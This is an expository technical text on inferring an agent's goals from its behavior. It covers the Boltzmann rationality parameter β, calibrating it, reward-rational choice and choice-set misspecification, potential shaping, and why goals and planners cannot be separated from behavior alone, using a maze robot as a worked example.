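Ghosal and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that if the agent always chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. Guessing β too low would then do no harm when the agent is flawless. This is true in test A, where the coin and the exit favor opposite turns equally strongly. But the proof needs a condition that they don't state, that no other candidate goal favors the agent's choice more strongly than the true goal does. If the coin and the gem are both on the left, a flawless robot that wants the coin turns left every time, but the gem makes left turns more likely than the coin does at every finite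 β. Ten left turns favor the gem by a factor of 6.4 at an assumed β of 1, and by only 1.07 at an assumed β of 5. A low guess therefore does harm here, because an observer who expects mistakes and sees none will conclude that the stakes are high.

*Proposition 2: the observer becomes more confident as the assumed β increases.* At β = 0, every goal predicts the same random behavior, so the observer's beliefs don't change. As β goes to infinity, the observer rules out every goal for which the observed choice was not the best. The proof covers these two extremes, and in test A confidence also rises steadily between them.

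*Proposition 3: if the agent makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β increases.* More exactly, when the choice loses the agent an amount L,

P(choice | true goal) ≤ exp(−βL)

Helzner shows that with three or more options, the probability of a second-best choice can rise slightly before it falls as β increases, but the bound always falls. If a robot that wants the coin makes one wrong turn in test B, that turn multiplies the odds that its goal is the exit rather than the coin by 1.6 at an assumed β of 0.2, by 28 at 1, and by 240 million at 5.

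Ghosal and colleagues then measured the effect in simulations. An agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, and its reward was a list of four numbers, one per color, with a vector length of 1. The observer considered 1,000 such lists and received five pieces of feedback, which were either demonstrations, choices between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot. The *default* observer assumed β = 1, the *oracle* used the true β, and the *fitted* observer used a β estimated beforehand from feedback on four other, known rewards. The researchers scored each observer by planning with its inferred reward and measuring how much true reward this lost, on a scale where 0 matches planning with the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random.

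When the feedback was very noisy, the default β was too high, and the fitted observer did much better than the default one and about as well as the oracle. When the default was too low, using it did little harm to the plans but made the estimates of the four numbers less accurate. Underestimating β therefore matters more to someone who wants to know the goal itself than to someone who wants a robot to act on it.

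*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for a different inference method. Its experiments used demonstrators at four values of β, from random to optimal, and tested each demonstrator with each of the four as the assumed value. Slightly underestimating β appeared to work better than overestimating it, although the effect also depended on the number of demonstrations.

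### Fitting β to biased behavior

An agent's mistakes may follow a pattern instead of being random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases. A *myopic* agent discounts future rewards too heavily. An agent with *extremal* bias pays attention to the most intense moments of a path and neglects the rest. An *optimistic* agent overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a pessimistic one underestimates it. Each agent chose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to its distorted values. The default observer therefore assumed the right amount of noise but did not account for the bias, while the oracle knew the bias exactly.

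Fitting β still helped with myopia and extremal bias. For an agent with both, the average loss was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. With a fitted β, the observer treated the bias as extra noise and took the agent's choices less literally. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default to 0.5 for myopic demonstrations, the default observer came closer to the other two, and when they raised it to 5, the gap widened. For optimism, fitting β made no difference, and the loss grew with the strength of the bias.

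The two results differ partly because an estimate of β transfers between rewards better for some agents than for others. For a myopic agent, the best-fitting β was nearly the same for every reward, so an estimate from one reward worked for another. For an optimistic agent, the best-fitting β varied much more. When the agent was extremely optimistic or pessimistic, the Boltzmann formula did not come close to matching its behavior with any candidate reward.

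However, a stable β and a close fit don't guarantee that the observer infers the right reward. With a discount factor of 0.1, the myopic agent's behavior fitted the Boltzmann formula well, and the best β hardly changed across rewards. The fitted observer still did worse than the oracle. An agent this shortsighted behaves much the same under many different rewards, so all the candidate rewards explained its behavior about equally well. An observer who checks only that the model predicts the agent's actions would not notice the problem.

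### Default values and calibration

The simplest approach is to leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the usual practice for methods that learn a reward from people's choices. Setting β to 1 is harmless when the learned reward can take any scale, because it then only fixes the reward's unit. In the maze, the observer has already put numbers on the coin, the exit and each meter of travel, so setting β to 1 means assuming how often the robot makes mistakes.

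The survey also mentions combining the Boltzmann formula with a lapse rate of 10 percent to limit the damage from a bad default. One wrong turn in test B can then favor the exit by a factor of at most 10, instead of 240 million, however high the assumed β is.

*Calibration* means measuring β instead of guessing it. The observer watches the agent pursue a known reward and picks the β that makes the agent's choices most probable. Suppose a robot known to want the coin turns left in 88 of 100 runs of test A. The log-odds of turning left are about 2 and its advantage is 1 unit, so β is about 2, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 in either direction. If the robot makes no mistakes, the estimate is finite only with a prior on β, such as the one Helzner uses.

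In their simulations, Ghosal and colleagues recovered β from 20 pieces of feedback with an average error of about 0.05. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) also uses two steps, in a setting where agents report their preferences to a central planner. The planner first estimates the product of β and an agent's costs from the agent's choices, then estimates β separately. A 10 percent error in β causes an error of about 10 percent in the inferred costs.

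Calibration is difficult when the observer can't choose the agent's goal. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one can give a person a reward function and then ask for feedback based on it. This worked well enough in a small study with seven volunteers, who could read the reward function on a screen. Researchers have no equally simple way to assign a goal to a commuter or a bee.

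### Inferring β together with the goal

Without a known reward, the observer can treat β as another unknown. This requires a prior p(β) and a fixed reward scale. The observer then averages over β, which statisticians call marginalizing:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × ∫ P(data | R, β) p(β) dβ

The observer should average the probability of the whole series of choices over β, because one β governs all of them. If the observer considers β values of 0.2, 1 and 5 equally likely beforehand, the careless robot's four left turns and six right turns give odds of 2.2 to 1 in favor of the exit. An observer who is sure that β is 5 would get odds of 22,000 to 1. A robot with β = 5 would almost never produce such a mixed series under either goal, so that value hardly contributes to the average.

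A low estimate of β can also be a sign that the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. If no candidate is right, the agent's actions look far from optimal for all of them, and the estimate falls. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a low estimate to detect a missing goal. A robot that learns from a person's corrections can then stop and ask for clarification. The sign is ambiguous, though, because a careless agent whose goal is on the list also produces a low β.

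Helzner simulated agents that choose among uncertain prospects according to their beliefs about the outcomes and the utility they attach to each outcome, then tried to infer β, the beliefs and the utilities jointly from their choices. The estimates of β were good. His 90 percent intervals contained the true value for 45 of 50 agents, although they were wider for agents with a high β. The beliefs and utilities remained poorly determined. An agent may choose a gamble because it thinks a win is likely or because it badly wants the prize, and both explanations predict almost the same choices.

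Helzner tried to separate them by adding choices with stated probabilities, so that the agent's own beliefs don't affect those choices. He proves that such choices determine the utilities exactly, given unlimited data and enough variety in the gambles. But when he replaced 25 of 50 ordinary choices with these, the intervals for the utilities narrowed by less than 1 percent. Doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in β by 27 percent. An observer may therefore learn how consistently an agent acts on its values long before learning what those values are. Even the good estimates of β depend on Helzner's fixed utility scale and his priors, because the choices determine only the product of β and the differences in expected utility.

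### Letting β vary

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that an agent can be reliable in familiar situations and erratic in others. The probability of a path is then proportional to exp(Σ β(s) r(s)), where r(s) is the reward in state s and the sum is over the states along the path.

Letting β depend on the state makes the scale ambiguity worse. Only the product β(s) r(s) appears in the formula, so the observer can multiply the reward in any one state by some factor and divide β there by the same factor without changing the predictions. A robot that goes straight through a red room may like red rooms a little and navigate them well, or like them a lot and navigate them badly. Data from one agent can't separate the two functions, so Lerner proposes observing several agents that share a reward but differ in skill. This helps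 but isn't enough, because the agents' behavior stays the same if the reward in red rooms doubles and every agent's β there halves. Lerner also assumes that both functions are weighted sums of a few known features, which rules out most such changes. The evidence so far is limited to a small simulated grid, where the parameters were recoverable. Lerner did not complete the planned comparisons on human data from a cooking game.

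Another approach is to set β from information other than the choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assigns each human comparison of two model outputs its own β, based on how reliable the comparison is likely to be. Comparisons with a low β have less influence on the inferred reward. This avoids the circularity in Lerner's model because the reliability estimate doesn't come from the reward being inferred, but the quality of the result depends on the quality of that estimate.

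An agent's errors can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality isn't a model of learning, so β would have to rise over time to represent an agent that explores at first and settles down later. The paper instead keeps β fixed and assumes that the agent's estimates of the rewards gradually approach the true ones. Early mistakes then come from wrong beliefs about the rewards, and an observer who treated them as noise would underestimate how consistently the agent acts on its beliefs.

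### Does β carry over to new tasks?

Calibration assumes that an agent is about as careful in the new task as in the old one. The best evidence comes from people, and it gives this assumption little support.

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. The models fitted to two of the tasks included a β. In one, participants learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, and the average temperature 1/β was 0.095 (β of roughly 10). In the other, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, the correct box switched without warning, and the average temperature was 0.33 (β of roughly 3). The temperatures differed more between the tasks than between people doing the same task. Poor estimation doesn't explain this result, because the same method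 detected the agreement in simulated agents whose parameters stayed the same across tasks. Participants who were noisier than average in one task tended to be noisier in the other, but the relationship was weak.

Some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than from how careful people are. When the correct box can switch at any time, occasionally trying the other one is useful, but the Boltzmann formula treats this as noise. The scale ambiguity may also contribute, because people who care less about a task's reward will appear to have a lower β in that task even if they are just as careful.

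Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, found a similar pattern among 548 adults who completed five tasks. The strongest correlation between β-like parameters from two different tasks was 0.23, and it rose to 0.35 when they estimated both tasks in one model to reduce measurement error. At 0.35, a person's β in one task accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in the other. Most of the study's parameters were more stable when people repeated the same task two weeks later than they were across tasks. β seems to describe how a person behaves in a particular task better than how they behave in general.

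These results favor calibrating on tasks that closely resemble the test and carrying over a range of β values instead of a single number. Calibration is harder for a trained network because it may not pursue the reward its developers trained it on. If they calibrate β as though the maze robot seeks the coin, but it learned to seek the exit, then in mazes where the coin lies elsewhere its trips to the exit look like failed attempts to reach the coin, and the estimate of β comes out too low. In mazes where the coin lies at the exit, the estimate may be accurate, but the developers would have to assume that it still applies when the coin is elsewhere. They could instead calibrate on a second network, trained with coins in random places so that its goal is less in doubt, but they would have to assume that the two networks make mistakes at the same rate.

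## Reward-rational choice: treating every response as a choice from a set

The Boltzmann formula needs a list of options as well as a β, because the sum in its denominator includes everything the agent could have done. So far, the maze robot's options have been to turn left or turn right. It could also have stood still, and an observer who adds that option may draw a different conclusion from the same left turn.

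Jeon and colleagues made the list an explicit part of the model. They wanted robots to learn from many kinds of human behavior, from demonstrations to hitting the off switch, and proposed treating each one as a *reward-rational choice*. The *choice set* C contains everything the person could have done, including what they did. The *grounding function* ψ maps each option to a trajectory of the robot, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. It is needed because reward functions score trajectories, and a shove or a spoken sentence isn't a trajectory. The probability of choosing option c is then

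P(c | R, C) = exp(β E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ_c′ exp(β E[R(ψ(c′))])

where E[R(ψ(c))] is the average total reward of the trajectories that c maps to, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential with the maximum-entropy argument described earlier. The formula is the same for every kind of response, and only C and ψ change:

| Response | Choice set | What each option maps to |
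|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Stop command | Pressing the button, or doing nothing | Pressing: the robot stays where it is. Doing nothing: the robot completes its plan |

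Suppose a person presses the stop button while a robot carries a vase across a wet floor. If stopping is worth 0 and β = 1, the person presses with probability 0.95 when the rest of the plan is worth −3, and with probability 0.05 when it is worth +3. The press is about 20 times as likely in the first case, so it is evidence that the plan was bad. The robot can learn this only if it knows that the person could have let it continue.

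The observer combines several responses by multiplying their probabilities, each computed with its own choice set, grounding and β. *MAVRL* (2026) uses this approach to learn rewards from several types of feedback at once.

An option can affect what a robot infers even when the person doesn't choose it. In one of Jeon and colleagues' simulations, a person could either stop a robot or correct its path, and every available correction led through lava. When the person chose to stop it, a robot that accounted for the unused corrections became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered only the stop command. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, the same reasoning led the robot to badly wrong conclusions.

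### Standing still as a third option

We can apply the framework to the maze robot by mapping each turn to the whole trip to the target in that direction, and standing still to staying at the junction for the rest of the run, as with the stop command. Staying there brings no reward and no penalty, so its value is 0 under both goals.

In tests A and B, the third option hardly matters, because every trip is worth at least 2 units and most are worth 4 or more. Now stretch the ring of test B from 12 meters to 24, leaving the coin 4 meters to the left and the exit directly opposite the robot. The coin is worth 6 units by the left-hand route and −10 by the right-hand one. The exit is 12 meters away in either direction, so a trip there costs more than the prize and is worth −2. At β = 1, the predictions are:

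| Ring | Options assumed | Coin: P(left) | Exit: P(left) | Factor in favor of coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | left, right | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Test A | left, right, still | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Test B | left, right | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Test B | left, right, still | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 24 meters | left, right | above 0.999 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 24 meters | left, right, still | 0.998 | 0.11 | 9.4 |

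On the long ring, a robot with the exit goal would usually stay where it is. A left turn shows that the trip was worth making for the robot, which fits the coin goal much better than the exit goal. With even priors, the observer's belief in the coin goal rises to 90 percent with the longer list but only to 67 percent with the shorter one.

The factor also depends on the grounding. If standing still instead maps to a short pause with no penalty, followed by whatever is best, then left and still are equally good for a robot with the coin goal. P(left) under that goal falls to one half, and the factor drops from 9.4 to 4.7.

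### Wrong sets and wrong coefficients

*Choice-set misspecification* means that the observer's list of options differs from the options the agent had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper pack next to them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer a taste for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

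Adjusting β can't fix this error. Suppose the maze robot wants the exit, but its steering is jammed and it can't turn right. In test A, it can go left, which is worth 4 units, or stand still for 0, so it nearly always goes left. An observer who lists left and right as the options will count each left turn as evidence for the coin. Lowering β only makes the observer settle on the wrong goal more slowly. If the list were right and only β were wrong, a robot that wanted the exit would turn right more often than left, and enough runs of test A would correct the observer at any positive β.

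Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by whether the best option was actually available to the agent, and by whether the assumed set is smaller than the real one, larger, or partly overlapping. They leave out cases where the agent picks something outside the assumed set, since the observer would notice the mistake at once.

To compare the classes, they simulated a person demonstrating a path across a grid of 400 squares, some with lava. The person chose the best path from a restricted set, and a robot inferred how much the person minded lava and how much they valued each extra step. The robot inferred these once assuming the true set and once assuming a wrong one. *Regret* is the true reward that the robot loses by planning with the second inference instead of the first. They ran 24 trials for each class.

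| Class | Best option | Assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Available to the agent | Smaller than the real set | 0.04 |
| A2 | Available to the agent | Larger than the real set | −0.04 |
| A3 | Available to the agent | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only on the observer's list | Larger than the real set | 0.23 |
| B3 | Only on the observer's list | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

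There is no class B1, because a list smaller than the real set can't contain an option that the agent lacks.

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most wrong sets didn't noticeably change what the robot did. This is less reassuring if the aim is to learn the goal itself, because quite different beliefs about a person's reward can lead the robot to choose the same path.

The high mean for B3 comes from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In B3, the agent's choice can be the worst option on the observer's list. In one example, the simulated person had only two poor paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative on the robot's list was shorter and had even less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked both lava and long walks. The jammed maze robot is also a B3 case because a left turn is the worse of the two options on its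 observer's list.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that some of these errors cancel out on average. Suppose the agent would make the same choice from either set, and the observer is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret, so the expected regret is zero. This explains the mirror-image results for A1 and A2. However, the theorem doesn't apply to an observer whose errors all run in one direction, such as one who always assumes the agent considered every feasible path.

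### Should the assumed set be large or small?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less so. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring toward a small one. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick can't help spilling some coffee. If the robot assumes that the person could have held the cup level, it infers that the person wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a perfectly rational agent, too large a set can make the observer certain of the wrong reward, while too small a set at worst teaches the observer nothing.

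Econometric results also support using the small set. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain that under the Boltzmann formula, an observer can leave out real options and still estimate preferences correctly, but adding options that the chooser never had biases the estimate. Leaving options out doesn't cause bias because, by Luce's axiom, the relative odds of two options don't depend on the others. On the 24-meter ring, an observer who ignores standing still has a valid model of the runs in which the robot moves, but loses the information that it moved. If the robot's motor never stops, though, standing still isn't an option, and an observer who includes it overstates the evidence from a left turn by a factor of nearly five.

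Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, found that their original method for building the smaller set from the agent's own past choices gave wrong estimates unless the set's members are treated symmetrically.

On balance, it seems safer for the observer to use a short list of options that the agent certainly has. Both B classes require an option on the observer's list that the agent lacks, so such a list rules them out. Freedman and colleagues' advice only turns B3 errors into B2 errors, and it wouldn't help the observer of the jammed robot. Adding standing still to that observer's list changes nothing, because standing still is worth 0 under both goals and each left turn still favors the coin by a factor of e^β.

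The two papers also differ on which sets make the robot overconfident. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, sets that were too small tended to do this, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that sets that are too large do it when the agent is perfectly rational. With a finite β, an extra option can raise or lower confidence. Adding standing still on the 24-meter ring raises the factor in favor of the coin from 2.0 to 9.4. But if the observer in test A counts two lanes in the left-hand corridor, the factor in favor of the coin from a turn into one of them falls from 2.7 to 2.0.

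A low estimate of β may also mean that the agent had fewer options than the observer assumed. Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five products, with a true preference weight of 2. This weight corresponds to β times the reward. When the model assumed that everyone had all five products but 30 percent of the people were missing one, it underestimated the weight by about 0.5. When those people had only two products to choose from, it underestimated the weight by 1.1.

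Watching the agent for longer reveals its options slowly, because it rarely picks the bad ones. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a person with two possible demonstrations, one worth 1 unit and the other worth 0. At β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent.

### Can the framework explain everything?

The main objection to reward-rational choice is that it can accommodate almost any response after the fact. Someone who insists that the robot wants the exit can explain its left turn in test A by saying that it never noticed the right-hand corridor. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that if nothing restricts which options a consumer considers, any choice fits any preference, because one can always claim that the consumer ignored everything except what they chose.

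The grounding allows the same maneuver, as when Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment as a choice of the trajectory the person had expected, which nobody observes. Researchers also model the same response in different ways. Jeon and colleagues treat a correction as a choice from all possible pushes, so moving a robot's arm 10 centimeters away from a table is evidence that 10 centimeters is better than both 5 and 20. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction as a choice between the corrected path and the original, so the same push is evidence only that 10 centimeters is better than none.

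A reviewer of the paper by Jeon and colleagues asked whether any feedback would not fit the framework, and numerical ratings come close. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a rating as a choice of a score for a given trajectory, and maps every score to that same trajectory. Under the formula, all scores are then equally probable whatever the reward, so a rating gives no information about the reward. Learning from ratings requires a further assumption that connects high scores with high rewards.

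As the objection says, the formula has little content until someone specifies C and ψ, but an observer who specifies both before the test gets predictions that can fail. On the 24-meter ring at β = 1, a robot with the exit goal should stand still in 79 percent of runs under the three-option list and in none under the two-option list. The observer can check this on a robot whose goal is less in doubt.

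It can also be enough to make a weaker assumption, as Masatlioglu and colleagues do, that removing an option the agent hadn't considered leaves the rest of its attention unchanged. Suppose a robot that makes no random errors turns left when everything is open, but stands still when the experimenter blocks the right-hand corridor. Blocking that corridor changed its choice, so the robot must have noticed the corridor and preferred left to right. However, Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) warn that models of limited attention are hardly testable when there are few alternatives, and the maze has only three. With so few, the observer does better to establish the choice set independently than to infer it from the choices.

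### When the agent is a trained network

Jeon and colleagues built the framework to model people who give feedback to robots, and several of its assumptions change when the observed agent is a trained network being tested.

The grounding is simpler for a network, because its actions are already the behavior that its goal scores, whereas a person's push has to be translated into robot behavior. Jeon and colleagues mention a version of their formula that maps each choice to an action and scores that action by its Q-value. This version is the Boltzmann model from the earlier sections. Effort is also easier to handle, because the maze robot's reward already includes a penalty for moving. A person may let a robot carry on because reaching for the button is a nuisance, and the basic model would count this as approval.

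A person who presses stop instead of correcting the robot may be choosing the more informative signal. Jeon and colleagues restrict that kind of inference to behavior that people use to communicate. A network's behavior usually isn't communication, so an observer shouldn't apply the inference to a network without evidence that its behavior is meant to inform someone.

The choice set is partly easier to establish. Developers know which actions a network can output, and an experimenter can add or remove options by opening and closing corridors. But a network may fail to use an action it has, much as the shopper missed the cheaper peanuts. If standing still never earned a reward in training, the robot may keep moving on the 24-meter ring even when neither direction is worth the trip. The two-option list would then describe the robot's choices better, even though its software allows three.

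Zeng and colleagues note that calculating the choice probabilities exactly requires knowing every available action, and for a language model that means every possible reply, which is far too many to list. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) raises the same difficulty for demonstrations, whose choice sets may be infinite. An experimenter can instead ask the model to pick from a few fixed answers and analyze only the replies that do so. If the Boltzmann formula holds across all replies, then by Luce's axiom it also holds within the shorter list. A default habit, such as picking the first answer, could still mislead the observer.

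## Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from errors

If the maze robot turns left in nearly every run of test A, it may want the coin and steer well, or it may want the exit and have a fault that reverses its steering commands. So far, the observer has avoided this ambiguity by assuming a behavioral model and inferring only the goal. If the observer tries to infer both from behavior, every goal fits under some behavioral model. A milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the behavioral model. It has its own remedies, so we discuss it first.

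### Different rewards, same behavior

Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and change the agent's reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state)

Researchers call this *potential shaping*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that it doesn't change the behavior of an agent that follows maximum causal entropy. Suppose the soft value of every state rises by its potential. The discounted future value of an action then rises by γ times the expected potential of the next state, which the last term of R′ cancels. This leaves Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s, so the choice probabilities don't change. Optimal values shift in the same way, so the argument also covers Boltzmann-rational and perfectly optimal agents.

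Under the coin goal, the robot loses 1 unit of reward for each meter it travels. Let Φ(s) be the distance from s to the coin by the shorter route. After shaping, the robot loses nothing for each meter toward the coin and 2 units for each meter away from it. In test A, a left turn is then worth 10 units instead of 5. A right turn is worth 9 instead of 4, because only the first half meter leads away from the coin. The advantage of turning left is still 1 unit, so at β = 1 the robot turns left in 73 percent of runs under either reward. The observer can't tell whether the robot's reward penalizes all travel or only travel away from the coin.

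The equivalent rewards can look even less alike. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) points out that when β is 1, the logarithm of the agent's policy is always one of the equivalent rewards. At the junction in test A, this reward gives −0.31 for a left turn and −1.31 for a right turn, and it gives nothing for the coin. Every state then has a soft value of 0, so an agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead and still reproduces the robot's choices.

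Under maximum causal entropy with a fixed reward scale, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term, a result from econometrics that Kang restates. If the observer instead assumes perfect optimality, more rewards are consistent with the same behavior, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

Changing the environment can shrink the set of equivalent rewards, because the shaping term depends on where actions lead. Suppose the experimenter opens a door 1 meter to the right of the junction, and the door leads straight to the coin. A robot that is penalized for every meter now gets 9 units by going right and 5 by going left. If the shaped reward for each stretch of corridor stays the same, a robot with that reward gets 9 units by going right and 10 by going left, so the better turn is now right under the first reward and left under the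 shaped one.

Economists often resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is known. For the maze robot, it could be standing still, with a reward of 0. The less often the robot stands still, the more it must expect to gain by moving, and the observer can calculate all the other rewards from this. The result matches the robot's actual goal only if the fixed value is right. This step isn't needed to calculate how much better one policy is than another in the same environment, because, as van der Laan and colleagues show, all the equivalent rewards give the same answer.

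### Every goal fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the behavioral model. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its behavioral model, which they call a *planner*. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

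The proofs assume that the observer knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. The policies are deterministic, but a state may contain the agent's whole history, so the results also cover agents that learn or act erratically.

The first half of Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The second half is that any planner capable of producing π does so for some reward. Observing the policy therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only the planners that could never have produced it.

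In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the behavior under a goal is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

An observer with no prior P(p) over planners has no likelihood either. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

Predicting what the agent will do requires only its policy, so the theorem does not prevent it. The distinction between goal and planner matters when one of them changes or when someone uses the goal separately. If the robot's goal was the exit all along, it will start turning right once an engineer repairs its steering. A developer who trains a more capable system on the inferred reward also needs that reward to be correct.

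How much could a person lose by acting on the wrong one? Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted reward. The regret Reg(π, R) is the value lost by following π instead of the best policy for R. For every policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any reward)

Let M be the largest possible regret, and R the reward for which it occurs. Reversing the sign of R turns its worst policy into the best one, so any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to M, and at least one of them is M/2 or more. Suppose someone has to choose a turn for the robot in test B without knowing whether its goal is to get the coin or avoid it. Either turn loses 0 or 4 units, depending on the goal, and choosing at random with equal probability loses 2 on average under both goals. No choice guarantees an expected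 loss below 2.

In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews, one referee saw little novelty in this part because the regret theorem already existed. The referee thought the main contribution was the argument that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

### Degenerate pairs for the maze robot

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs of this kind *degenerate*. They construct three, which they compare with the pair that people would find reasonable and with that pair's mirror image, in which both the reward and the planner have the opposite sign. The reversed planner −p treats any reward R as p would treat −R. Suppose the robot always takes the shorter way to the coin. The pairs then look like this:

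| Pair | Planner | Reward | Left turn in test A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Takes the action with the highest value | 10 for the coin, −1 per meter | 5 is more than 4 |
| Sign-reversed | Takes the action with the lowest value | −10 for the coin, +1 per meter | −5 is less than −4 |
| Indifferent | Takes the shorter way to the coin whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The planner always does this |
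| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the turn the robot makes, 0 for any other | 1 is more than 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the turn the robot makes, 0 for any other | −1 is less than 0 |

The pairs agree in every maze because the last three are built from whatever the robot does in that maze. If the experimenter moves the coin and the robot follows it, the greedy pair's reward function rewards the new turn. Testing the robot in more environments therefore doesn't help here, though it did with potential shaping.

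The pairs imply different things about the robot's errors. With a reward of zero, the robot can't make a mistake, because no outcome is better than another. Under the greedy pair, every action is optimal, so even driving into a dead end would be what the robot wanted. Under the sign-reversed and anti-greedy pairs, it always does the worst thing it can.

### Does simplicity help?

When many hypotheses fit the data, statisticians often favor the simple ones. The most general way to do this uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. A simplicity prior then halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program length.

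Armstrong and Mindermann first show that degenerate pairs are almost as simple as a compatible pair can be. Their argument starts with the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. A short addition that applies the planner to the reward makes the program output the agent's policy. A second short addition turns that policy into a degenerate pair, for example one whose planner returns the policy for every reward and whose reward is zero. If the two additions take at most c bits in total, the shortest program for the degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair, however complicated the agent is.

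The sign-reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Its program is the original one with two extra instructions, which negate the reward and then make the planner negate whatever reward it receives. Repeating the operation restores the original pair, so neither program can be more than c bits longer than the other. For the maze robot, there may be no difference in length. "10 for the coin, −1 per meter, take the highest" and "−10 for the coin, +1 per meter, take the lowest" are about equally long. Which one counts as simpler depends on whether the programmer is used to maximizing rewards or minimizing costs.

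The second step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture, supported by informal arguments, that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A description of a real person's planner would need a great deal of detail about biases. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. A pair that matches one person's judgments must encode all these choices. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure that extracts preferences from behavior, despite several thousand years of trying.

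This step has a gap, because a reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, which is complex too. For example, the shortest program that prints a robot's turn at every junction in a million mazes may well be one that finds the coin, works out the shortest route and prints the first turn. That program already contains the reasonable pair. A degenerate pair has to contain the policy, so its shortest program would include the same steps and a few more.

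Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the reasonable pair contains information the policy lacks: which choices are errors and how bad those errors are. Under the degenerate pairs this information is trivial, since the agent either never errs or always errs as badly as possible. But the shortest program for something often computes more than it outputs, so a pair that contains more information than the policy may not need a longer program. The conjecture is plausible for people, because any description of their behavior would have to include many quirks. It is less convincing for a small network trained on one task, although the shortest program for such a network might also be a set of rules of thumb with no goal in it.

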